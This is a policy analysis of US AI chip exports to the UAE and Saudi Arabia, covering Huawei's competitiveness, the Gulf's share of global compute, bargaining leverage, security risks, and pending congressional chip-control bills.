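The UAE has refused American demands before. In 2021 it suspended talks on a $23 billion arms purchase that included 50 F-35 fighter jets. US officials wanted it to limit Huawei's role in its 5G network because they feared China could use the network to gather intelligence on the jets. The UAE also objected to the cost and to restrictions on how it could use the jets. It kept Huawei in the network and did not buy the F-35s.

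The UAE could make that decision partly because it could buy other fighters and because Huawei's telecoms equipment was good and plentiful. Huawei's AI chips are not good or plentiful enough, at least for the largest projects. If Washington refused to sell, the UAE would also have options besides China. G42 already owns data centres in the United States, and Emirati companies could rent American chips in Europe or use American models over the internet. These options would disappoint a government that wants the machines on its own soil, but they would probably provide more compute than Huawei could.

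A complete US refusal would remove some of the UAE's reasons for caution about working with China. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, so it would have little reason to keep that promise if the chips stopped coming. A small Huawei cluster for government use might then be attractive, even if it could never replace Stargate UAE.

### Washington's programmes to compete with China

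The Trump administration has based two programmes on the idea that countries will buy Chinese AI if they can't easily buy American AI. President Trump created the first, the American AI Exports Program, by executive order in July 2025. It invites groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. A government that lacks the expertise to assemble these itself can buy them together, as it could from Huawei.

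If the Commerce Department selects a package as a priority, the companies can seek government loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help. The buyer gets a working system and possibly cheaper financing, but no exemption from the export rules.

The second programme, Pax Silica, is a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025. Members sign a non-binding declaration promising to cooperate on supply chains from minerals to data centres, depend less on suppliers that could coerce them, and protect sensitive technology. In return, they can take part in joint projects and investment with the United States and other members.

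Joining Pax Silica does not bring automatic access to chips. Qatar joined in January 2026, the same month as the UAE, but its companies still need licences. TNW reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the coalition, has said G42's monitoring system might spread to other members. Pax Silica would then support the export controls more than its declaration does now. But monitoring might put off countries such as Malaysia, which is determined not to take sides, according to The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026).

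### How strong is the argument, and for how long?

Sacks's argument is strongest if Huawei needs only a small initial presence in the Gulf. Two thousand chips are about 0.1% of its yearly output, and Beijing backs its campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad, so it could supply several such projects for the publicity alone. Local engineers would learn its software, and the buyer might order more once supply improved. The F-35 dispute suggests that Huawei would then be hard to replace.

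McGuire and other critics have the stronger argument on scale. Huawei can't supply the hundreds of thousands of chips that the Gulf wants, so the threat of Chinese competition can't justify selling that many. The United States could also limit sales without refusing them all. The 2023 rules and the AI Diffusion Rule both allowed licensed exports to the Gulf, which could have supplied small government projects, where Huawei is most competitive, under conditions set by Washington. The risk of losing the Gulf to China is a good reason to sell it some chips, but a weak one for letting G42 buy unlimited numbers without a licence.

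The critics' argument may not hold beyond this decade. Epoch expects Huawei to run out of stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, so Huawei's output could fall in 2027. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, which is still less than the UAE's reported yearly allowance and only about 1% of what Nvidia would make.

But Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly. Epoch calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for them, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Supplying G42's current yearly share would take about 2% of Huawei's output, down from 28% in 2026. Huawei's chips would still be three or four years behind Nvidia's, and the Gulf would probably want more compute by then, but China could make a serious offer. Washington can probably ask for more in return for its chips now than it could in 2030. This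 is therefore a poor time to grant approvals with no end date.

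## Do the partnerships shift technological power?

The partnerships have moved very little technological power to the Gulf so far, because few of the planned chips are running. If the UAE and Saudi Arabia completed their main plans, they might host up to 8% of the world's AI compute in 2030. American companies would probably use most of it, and they would control the best models running there. The Gulf states could also interrupt computing that others depend on, which could give them more influence than their share of the chips alone would.

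"Power" can mean four things here. A country can host data centres, which lets it tax, regulate and inspect them. Its companies can own chips and decide who rents them. Its companies can also control models, which means holding the weights and deciding what a model may do and for whom. The country may also be able to withhold chips, sites or models from someone who needs them. A single deal can divide these kinds of power among different parties. If OpenAI runs its models in Abu Dhabi on chips that the Emirati company G42 bought, the UAE hosts the chips and G42 owns them, but OpenAI controls the models.

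### How many chips fit in a gigawatt?

Companies usually announce Gulf projects in megawatts, so comparing them with other countries' compute means converting megawatts into chips. Humain's October 2026 plan has about 27,000 chips in 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 200 megawatts supports about 64,000 chips, 1 gigawatt about 320,000, and 5 gigawatts about 1.6 million.

But 3.1 kilowatts is an average of two kinds of chip. Humain's Blackwell chips work out at 2.3 kilowatts each and its newer Vera Rubin chips at 3.3. A GB300 rack is specified at about 165 kilowatts for 72 chips, which is also 2.3 kilowatts each. It is often unclear whether an announced figure includes cooling. If cooling and other equipment added 25%, each GB300 would need 2.9 kilowatts.

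Real sites can run more chips per megawatt. According to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 GB200s on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. NVIDIA promised Humain "several hundred thousand" chips in 500 megawatts, which implies 2.5 kilowatts or less per chip.

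| Basis | Kilowatts per chip | Chips in 200 MW | Chips in 1 GW | Chips in 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's October 2026 plan | 3.1 | 64,000 | 320,000 | 1.6 million |
| GB300 racks plus 25% for cooling | 2.9 | 70,000 | 350,000 | 1.7 million |
| GB300 racks alone | 2.3 | 87,000 | 440,000 | 2.2 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 2.0 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 2.5 million |

The number of chips is therefore uncertain by more than half. The amount of compute is easier to estimate, because newer chips draw more power but also do more work. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the two GB300 rows give between 0.9 million and 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and equalled about 1.7 million H100s, or 0.9 million per gigawatt, with a somewhat older mix of chips. A million H100-equivalents per gigawatt is a reasonable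 rule of thumb, though it will be too low once Vera Rubin chips are common.

### The Gulf's share of the world's compute

Stanford University's AI institute found that the world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, a total that had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Stanford HAI, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports slower growth in recent sales, with the compute sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the 17.1 million figure is for the end of 2025, these rates imply a world total of 43 to 56 million by the end of 2026. The table uses 50 million.

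| Compute | Status in December 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Acquired since 2022 | 36 million | 72% |
| China | Acquired since 2022 | 5 million | 10% |
| Microsoft's UAE sites, November 2025 count | Operating | 7,000 | 0.01% |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Built but not in use | 200,000 | 0.4% |
| Stargate UAE, other 800 MW | Planned or under construction | 800,000 | 1.6% |
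| Rest of the UAE–US campus | Planned | 4 million | 8% |
| Humain's 3 GW target for 2030 | Mostly planned | 3 million | 6% |

Humain's AMD systems are also running, but nobody has published how many chips they contain. Epoch AI estimated the American and Chinese percentages from customs records and included the chips that China makes itself.

The finished Emirati campus would hold about as much compute as China has today, but most of it will take years to build, and everyone else is building too. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom takes under seven weeks to ship as much compute as the whole of Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that AI data centres will probably use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. If so, the campus would account for less than 5% of the total,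 or less than 8% together with Humain's 3 gigawatts.

The American share of AI compute is still rising. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch's data. China had 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its share of compute was closer to 10% because its chips are weaker.

China's true share may be higher if customs records miss smuggled chips. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. They sell much of that data to subscribers, so outsiders can check only part of it. If they are right, more restricted compute has already reached China than Stargate UAE will hold when finished.

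Some rankings greatly exaggerate the Gulf's position. A chart by Voronoi (2025) put the UAE second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to be more than 120 times as powerful as an H100, and the total exceeds what the whole world had at the time. The chart probably counts planned data centres as if they existed.

Comparisons in gigawatts can also mislead. The world's AI chips needed just over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* explains that this figure adds up only the chips' own maximum ratings. A data centre also has to power the rest of each server, the network and the cooling, so treating 1 gigawatt in Abu Dhabi as nearly a tenth of the world total overstates its share.

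### Who owns the chips and controls the models?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Google alone had about a quarter. G42 would own much less even if its plans succeeded. Under the UAE deal as American officials were still negotiating it, G42 would reportedly have received a fifth of the chips, equivalent to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over several years, according to Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*. That was about four times what the Biden rules would have allowed G42, but Meta planned to put a similar number in one data centre in Louisiana.

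Owning chips gives a company less power if someone else chooses the customers. PC Gamer quotes Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, as saying that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data centre operator". He also wanted the cloud provider to be American. Under those terms, an Emirati owner would earn income from the chips but have little say over who used them.

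The US government has not applied Lutnick's condition everywhere. Humain itself sells cloud services on its AMD chips, and the July 2026 rule lets G42 use chips without an American operator. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that the Gulf deals differ greatly in how they divide control between American companies and the host. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* argues that the United States needs to understand these differences to preserve its influence over how the sites are run.

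The partnerships shift control over models the least. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host country does not automatically control the models that foreign companies train there, and that any version it managed to keep would become outdated without the developer's updates. TechAfrica News reports that xAI plans to train future versions of Grok in Saudi data centres, but the announcement does not give Saudi Arabia the weights.

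The Gulf states may soon have enough chips of their own to train their own models. If G42 got a fifth of the campus, it would have about 1 gigawatt. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later. G42 would still need researchers and good training data, and the leading developers would have far more than a gigawatt by the time G42's was running. Emirati developers have so far relied on other developers' work, as when they built K2 Think on one of Alibaba's open models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that hosting large clusters may help a country attract researchers, and attracting them is probably the Gulf's best chance of catching up.

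### What can Washington and the Gulf withhold from each other?

The US government has the most control over chips that have not shipped yet. This was clear in Southeast Asia after the November 2026 rule. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four countries there, and Dell and Super Micro told customers they could not ship servers already on order. Banks paused related loans, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their Nvidia chips, according to reports that Nanos and colleagues collected. All this happened within about two weeks. BIS could do the same to the Gulf by changing a rule.

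Installed chips are harder to take away. Their owner can keep running them after supplies are cut off, but the cluster will gradually shrink as parts fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most due to hardware faults. An operator without spare parts would have to strip some machines to repair others. Nvidia could also stop providing software updates and engineers, which would do more harm as new models came to depend on newer software.

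American companies can withdraw access to models much faster. OpenAI could shut out an Emirati ministry within minutes. The White House showed it was willing to order something similar when it briefly barred foreigners from the most advanced American models.

If US companies used four-fifths of the Abu Dhabi campus, a general ban on chip exports to the UAE would mainly hurt OpenAI, Microsoft and their customers. Washington could avoid this by removing only G42 from its list of approved entities, because BIS approves each company by name.

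The UAE's main leverage is its control over electricity and permits. Its officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritise AI sites, and could presumably tell them to stop. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of data centres in ten countries and found that how soon a site gets power affects its returns more than any other cost or policy they tested. A year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. They estimated that a typical project takes 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, before counting the effects of the Iran war.

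Cheap energy gives Gulf states less leverage than people often assume, since electricity costs an American AI data centre less than 5% of its revenue in one model. Companies will instead pay for a quick connection to the grid. Nexithon Technologies makes a similar argument about Saudi Arabia's spending on power lines, suggesting that whoever controls the connection will set the terms for everyone else.

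The Gulf states might be able to use compute as leverage, as they once used oil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to switch it off. The Gulf's plans would give it about that much. Nobody can stockpile compute as governments stockpile oil, so users would have no reserves. While chips are scarce, developers would also struggle to replace several gigawatts of compute quickly.

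Still, the comparison with oil has limits. Oil left in the ground keeps its value, but operators replace AI chips every three to six years, so a chip loses much of its value while it sits idle. A working 100-megawatt site of Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month, according to the Carnegie model. Switching off Stargate UAE would lose about $2 billion a month, some of it G42's. It would also scare away future tenants, and the UAE could get replacement chips only from the United States, which it would have just threatened.

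The Gulf states can also withhold money, but American developers can usually find other investors. Gulf money that leaves the US can go to places other than China. MGX is backing a French–Emirati data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion, which gives the UAE some influence in Europe and a place to invest if relations with Washington worsen. The venture would probably still need American chips.

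The partnerships could make the Gulf states a new AI power or leave them hosting technology that others control. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the states want to become "the new AI oil states", selling intelligence instead of fuel. TNW argues that they are dependent, because each of G42's concessions to Washington "bought a permission rather than a settlement". Hancock adds that the region's plans rely so heavily on Nvidia that any dramatic change in the company's strategy would leave the region vulnerable.

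For now "landlord" is the better description, but bargaining power tends to move towards a host country once foreigners have invested there. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. A mining company can demand good terms before it digs, but it loses leverage afterwards because it cannot move the mine. An American company with $30 billion of equipment in Abu Dhabi would be in a similar position. But a data centre needs new chips every few years, whereas a mine can produce for decades without the company that dug it. Each replacement gives Washington another chance to set terms, unless it has already given the buyer permanent access.

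### War and seizure

Iran can also cut off Gulf compute by destroying data centres, as its strikes on Amazon's showed in March 2026. Losing the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would reduce the world's AI compute by less than half a percent, and OpenAI could survive that. Losing a finished 5-gigawatt campus would be far more serious, which is a good reason for the UAE to spread the later phases across different sites.

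The threat makes Gulf compute more expensive even if no more missiles land. Many commercial policies exclude war damage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that $100 million of war cover in the Gulf cost $5 million, 19 times the earlier price. At that rate, full cover for the $30 billion Stargate UAE would cost $1.5 billion, though insurers may not offer that much. The fighting has also disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which bring in building materials, and may deter the engineers that large projects need.

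In the Carnegie model, a short war would push returns in the UAE from 3.5% above those in the United States to about 1.7% below. A long war would leave them 7.8% below, putting the UAE sixth out of the ten countries. The long-war case assumes that insurance costs only 1% of the investment a year, so returns would fall further if insurers kept charging close to 5%. Epoch AI expected in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the global build-out, but could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

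Seizure by a host government is a more remote danger, and no Gulf government is known to have threatened it. But Gulf governments have taken over foreign companies' most valuable assets before. Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco's American owners in stages between 1973 and 1980, and those companies kept buying its oil.

Seizing chips would be much less rewarding. A government that took over Stargate UAE would get perhaps 400,000 chips that lose value every year, and would lose its supply of new ones. It might also lose American military protection during a war. More plausibly, the host would increase pressure gradually, demanding more capacity for its own companies, a local partner, or higher taxes from tenants who cannot easily leave. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count this kind of pressure among the benefits of hosting, since a government can negotiate more easily with a company that has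 already invested in its territory.

### Stolen weights

To serve users from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to load model weights onto machines there. A thief who copied a leading model's weights would get the result of an enormous investment without moving any chips, and even a very large model fits on a few portable drives. Developers can encrypt the files and limit who may copy them, but the machines must decrypt the weights to run the model. Anyone who controls the building, or has an employee inside it, has more ways to attack than a remote hacker.

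G42 and Microsoft told CSIS researchers touring one of G42's data centres that its security matched typical American commercial standards, and the researchers found nothing to contradict this. But CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* questions whether commercial standards will be enough to stop government-backed hackers in either the UAE or the United States. Moving a model from an ordinary commercial data centre in the United States to a similar one in the UAE may therefore add little risk of remote hacking. The extra risk comes mainly from people who can reach the site in person, including the host country's security services, which an American company could hardly keep out if they had a legal order.

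No public evidence shows that anyone has stolen model weights from a Gulf data centre. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping their newest models at home and running only older ones abroad, although this would make the Gulf sites less useful. US export rules do not push developers to do this, now that the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on weights are gone.

Stolen model weights would be more useful to China than to the UAE, because a Chinese developer could study the model and build on it, while an Emirati company can already buy access to it legally. The thief would still need chips to run the model for many users, and the copy would be out of date within months.

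### Surveillance and military use

US controls are designed to keep Gulf compute away from China, but they do much less to stop Gulf governments from using it against their own people. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say these governments want AI for "surveillance and social control". Hawkins and colleagues reported that some American officials questioned the UAE deal in 2025 because of the Gulf's human-rights record.

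There is some precedent in the UAE. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was a government spying tool. Corporate records linked the app to G42. ToTok denied the accusation.

It would be hard to prevent this by limiting the number of chips. Recognising faces or sorting through intercepted messages takes a tiny fraction of the compute in a 1-gigawatt cluster, and the Gulf states could do much of it with Chinese equipment or open models. More compute would let them do it better, for example by having a capable model read every message instead of searching for keywords. The best safeguard is a developer that watches how its model is used and can cut off a customer, but a developer cannot do either when a government runs an open model on its own chips.

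Hosting also gives the UAE potential access to foreign users' data. An Indian or Kenyan user's conversations with a model might be processed at the Abu Dhabi campus, where Emirati authorities could order a company to hand them over.

The US government has openly accepted military use, since its July 2026 rule covers the UAE's armed forces. The UAE therefore gains some military power from the partnership. Whether that serves American interests depends on the UAE's future wars, and the chip rules give Washington very little say in those.

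### A loss to the United States, or relief?

People who support building in the Gulf argue that the United States is running short of electricity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said his company's biggest problem is power. By one estimate, the American grid added only about 50 gigawatts of steady capacity between 2000 and 2023, and power sources connected in 2023 had waited five years on average. Several states have considered blocking new data centres. If American companies have chips they cannot power at home, the United States loses nothing when they run them in Abu Dhabi, and the companies benefit.

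Others, such as Chris McGuire, see the same data centre as a loss because it worsens the American chip shortage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the US should work with the Gulf but not depend on it. They point out that Washington has just spent heavily to bring chip manufacturing home from one dangerous region, and say it would be foolish to move data centres to another. They would rather spread them among democracies such as Canada, Finland and Australia.

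The disagreement is largely about whether chips or power are in shorter supply. In 2026, chips still seem to be. If power were the tighter limit, the American share of new compute should be falling as companies look for electricity elsewhere, but it rose to 78% in the first half of the year. McGuire's argument is therefore strong for now, though it may weaken later in the decade if the American grid cannot meet demand.

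Even then, the Gulf could offer only limited relief. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, while running 100 gigawatts of AI data centres for a year takes about 880. The 5-gigawatt campus alone would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, more than 5% of the region's output.

Another argument for the partnerships, separate from power shortages, is that they spread American technology abroad. David Sacks said during the 2025 talks with the UAE that the country that builds its network of partners fastest will win. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, similarly argues that clear security standards for these chip sales encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. On this view, a data centre in Abu Dhabi extends American power as long as it runs on American chips under American rules. John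 Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, did not reject the UAE deal outright in 2025 but wanted "verifiable guardrails" before it went further.

Location does matter for test 3, which is whether a partnership moves capacity out of US control. The campus fails this test in part because the UAE will control the land, the electricity and the police, although American companies will run most of the machines. This probably won't weaken the United States much against China.

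Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the lead falls from seven times in 2027 to between three and five times in 2030. If it cracks down on renting and smuggling and stops licensing H200s, the lead is twelve times in 2027 and between five and seventeen times in 2030, depending mainly on how many chips China can make.

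If the United States would otherwise have about 70 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2030 and a fivefold lead, moving the entire 5-gigawatt campus from Texas to Abu Dhabi would reduce the lead to about 4.6 times. If American companies kept the use of four-fifths of the campus, they would lose only 1 gigawatt, and the lead in compute they could use would be about 4.9 times.

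## Would the rules before Congress close the gaps?

The rules before Congress would close some of the gaps that lead to China but would leave the UAE's licence-free access in place. Congressional negotiators have attached three bills to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales to China, the Chip Security Act on smuggling, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. None had become law by 9 December 2026.

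The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and spending limits for the US military. Legislators like to attach other bills to it because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The House Rules Committee was due to consider it the next day, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). President Trump would then have to sign it. He vetoed the 2021 defence bill, but Congress overrode him.

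### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS currently refuses to license Nvidia's Blackwell chips for China, but the administration could change that policy at any time. The AI Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to supply chips above a set performance level to companies from China and other "countries of concern", according to the South Korean newspaper 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). Commerce could not change that level for 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the ban on Blackwells would last until at least June 2028.

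The ban would mainly stop Trump from offering China Blackwell chips in a trade deal. Such an offer was a real possibility, because he said in August 2025 that he might allow a slower version of Blackwell, and he had already relaxed the limits on the H20. The ban would not reduce China's legal supply, since nobody may sell it Blackwells now. On test 4, which concerns US bargaining power, Washington would lose something it could offer Beijing, but Beijing would find it harder to demand the chips.

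Less powerful chips that still need a licence, such as the H200, could go to China under conditions. Shipments of each model to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity supplied to customers in the United States. BIS's January 2026 rule already sets the same limit, so the cap would probably not have prevented the nearly 880,000 approvals that the House Foreign Affairs Committee made public. The conditions also would not affect chips that need no licence, such as the graphics cards Chinese companies are ordering in the millions.

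Republican senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, presents it as a way to write Trump's existing policy into law. The July version would also have banned blanket approvals, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Before licensing weaker chips, Commerce would have had to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or let unauthorised users access the chips remotely.

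The December text would also require Commerce to send Congress each application and proposed licence at least 15 days before approval, 부산일보 reported. A few days before negotiators released the text, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, gave the notice period as 30 days.

Congress could object publicly within fifteen days, but stopping a sale would be much harder. If the process resembles the one for arms exports, Congress would have to pass a resolution against the sale and probably override a veto, and it has never blocked an arms sale that way.

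### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require data-centre AI chips sent abroad to have a security mechanism that can reveal diversion after they leave the United States. The requirement would apply to friendly countries too, so it would cover chips in Abu Dhabi that need no export licence. 부산일보 expects it to affect the Nvidia chips that South Korean companies buy.

Much depends on which mechanism Commerce chooses. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It allowed Commerce to satisfy the requirement with any one of software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Just before the December text came out, Faisal still described a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

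The law might achieve very little if Commerce relied on scheduled audits. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly set up dummy servers to prepare for inspections. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, sensibly argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, so that a dishonest owner has no time to prepare.

The March version gave Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the first mechanisms and write a rule on reporting failed checks and suspected tampering. Stronger mechanisms might not have become mandatory for about four years. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline, the first checks could start as late as December 2027.

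### How to check where a chip is

A company can check a chip's location over the internet without GPS. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the response time limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

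Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most about 1,000 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 km. China is more than 2,000 km from Dubai, so a chip that responds to a server in Dubai within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China.

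Indirect cables and busy equipment slow the reply, which makes a chip look farther away than it is. An honest operator's chip can therefore fail the test, but a smuggler cannot make a distant chip look close by adding delays. Using servers in several cities narrows the area further. The method can often identify a country or region but not a particular building. It should work well in the Gulf, which is far from China, and less well in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border.

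The method has other limits. If a smuggler disconnected a chip from the internet, BIS would learn that the chip had stopped responding but not where it was. Someone who extracted the secret key could make another machine respond in the chip's place, though chip makers design their hardware to prevent this. If G42 sold a rack to an unapproved company across the street, the delay would hardly change. A chip rented to a Chinese developer would pass every test because it would not have moved.

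BIS would also need to know where each chip is supposed to be, because a reply from Malaysia is suspicious only if the chip should be somewhere else, such as Abu Dhabi. Rehman criticises the March version for allowing Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but not requiring it to.

Objections to location checks concern cost, security and customers' trust. The cost should be modest for chips that can already sign messages, but much higher if the checks require regular site visits or new hardware, which takes years to design. Nvidia weakened the cost objection on 30 November 2026, when it said that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reported that the software can track processors for US government audits.

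One security objection to location checks is that hackers could exploit any chip feature that outsiders can reach. Nvidia argued in 2025 that building backdoors or "kill switches" into chips would create dangerous weaknesses. A location check requires neither, because the chip only has to sign a number, not reveal customers' data or accept a command to shut down. But badly written software could still give an attacker a way in, so independent experts would need to test it.

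Trust may be a harder problem, since buyers have to believe that the checks do nothing else. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, they cited American proposals to track chips. Gulf governments that want to keep their computing private might also dislike the checks, but for now they would probably accept them because they have no other large supplier.

### The MATCH Act

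The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including equipment from America's allies. The Commerce Department would have to issue rules within 150 days of enactment, or by about the end of May 2027 if Trump signs the bill in December. If an allied government did not adopt similar controls, the United States would apply US controls to that country's equipment, according to the South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo. The Dutch government has called this reach beyond American borders unacceptable.

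The listed equipment includes the Dutch company ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and advanced bonding tools, which join pieces of silicon. Factories already operating in China would be exempt from the new countrywide equipment controls if a company based outside the countries of concern continued to own and run them. The exemption should protect the existing plants of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

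Negotiators weakened the bill. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the final version would require them to get US permission, Faisal reported. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, agreed that the final version was softer but said it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

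The MATCH Act would not directly address data centres in the Gulf, but it could affect whether China becomes an alternative chip supplier. Huawei cannot get enough of the high-bandwidth memory it needs for its AI chips, and manufacturers use bonding tools to stack that memory. Huawei might have enough chips to make the Gulf a serious offer around 2030, and restricting these tools could delay that. The effect would probably be gradual, because Chinese factories could keep using the many advanced machines they already own.

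### Remote access

The defence bill would also require Chinese companies to get permission from Commerce to use advanced chips abroad through the cloud above a certain scale. The House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026 to give BIS authority over such rentals. The defence bill now includes language on remote access that Senator Dave McCormick supports, so Congress can require the controls without passing the separate bill.

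BIS already restricts large rentals under its November 2026 rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called that rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). But the rule is interim. BIS is accepting comments on it until about 18 January 2027 and could later weaken or withdraw it. An act of Congress would force Commerce to keep some licence requirement for remote access, although Commerce would still decide which licences to grant.

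Neither measure seems to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its rule for "overseas data centers", and 부산일보 describes the bill's requirement as covering chips abroad. ByteDance's reported rentals from Oracle in the United States could therefore remain legal.

### What would change for each route?

The table combines the three bills with the remote-access requirement in the same defence bill.

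| Route or deal | Coverage | What would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Partly covered | New chips sent abroad would need a mechanism to detect diversion | Chips smuggled earlier, and possibly any exported before the checks begin |
| Purchases by Chinese subsidiaries | Covered for new top-end chips | Commerce would have to refuse licences that it can now grant | Chips already installed, which BIS currently lets genuine operators keep using |
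| Rented capacity | Partly covered | Large rentals abroad would need permission by law | Small rentals, and probably rentals inside the United States |
| Licensed sales to China | Partly covered | No Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months; Congress would see other licences in advance | H200 sales within the 50% limit, and cards that need no licence |
| Licence-free shipments to the UAE | Partly covered | New chips would need a mechanism to detect diversion | G42's exemption, with no limit on quantity |

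The bills are weakest on the UAE. They would not repeal the July 2026 rule, require G42 to change owners, or limit how many chips it may buy. They might also come too late to affect its next deliveries, because G42's licence-free access lasts until April 2027 and Commerce might not require security mechanisms until December 2027. G42 could receive many chips before then, and it is unclear whether the requirement would ever apply to them. Nvidia's own software may cover some of these chips sooner, if Nvidia treats G42 as a neocloud.

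For Saudi Arabia, the main protection would still be the licence Humain needs for each new batch of chips. Location checks would help Commerce confirm that the chips stayed where Humain said they were, but Commerce would learn nothing from them about Humain's foreign cloud customers, who would matter more.

The defence bill also addresses the copying of American models through distillation. Within 210 days of enactment, the government would have to decide whether to put the operators of fake-account networks on an export blacklist for helping developers do this. Blacklisting might deter the intermediaries Chinese developers use to reach models such as Claude, but they could set up new companies under other names.

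### Why Congress is acting now

Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the three measures gained momentum after a scandal at Nvidia, as legislators examined China's access to American chips. In November 2026 it emerged that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in the smuggling investigation. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

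Work on these measures began before the scandal, however. Banks had added the AI Overwatch Act to the Senate's defence bill in July. BIS had been studying Chinese rentals since at least August, although Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the remote-access rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal's main effect was probably to make it harder for Nvidia's allies in Congress to oppose the measures.

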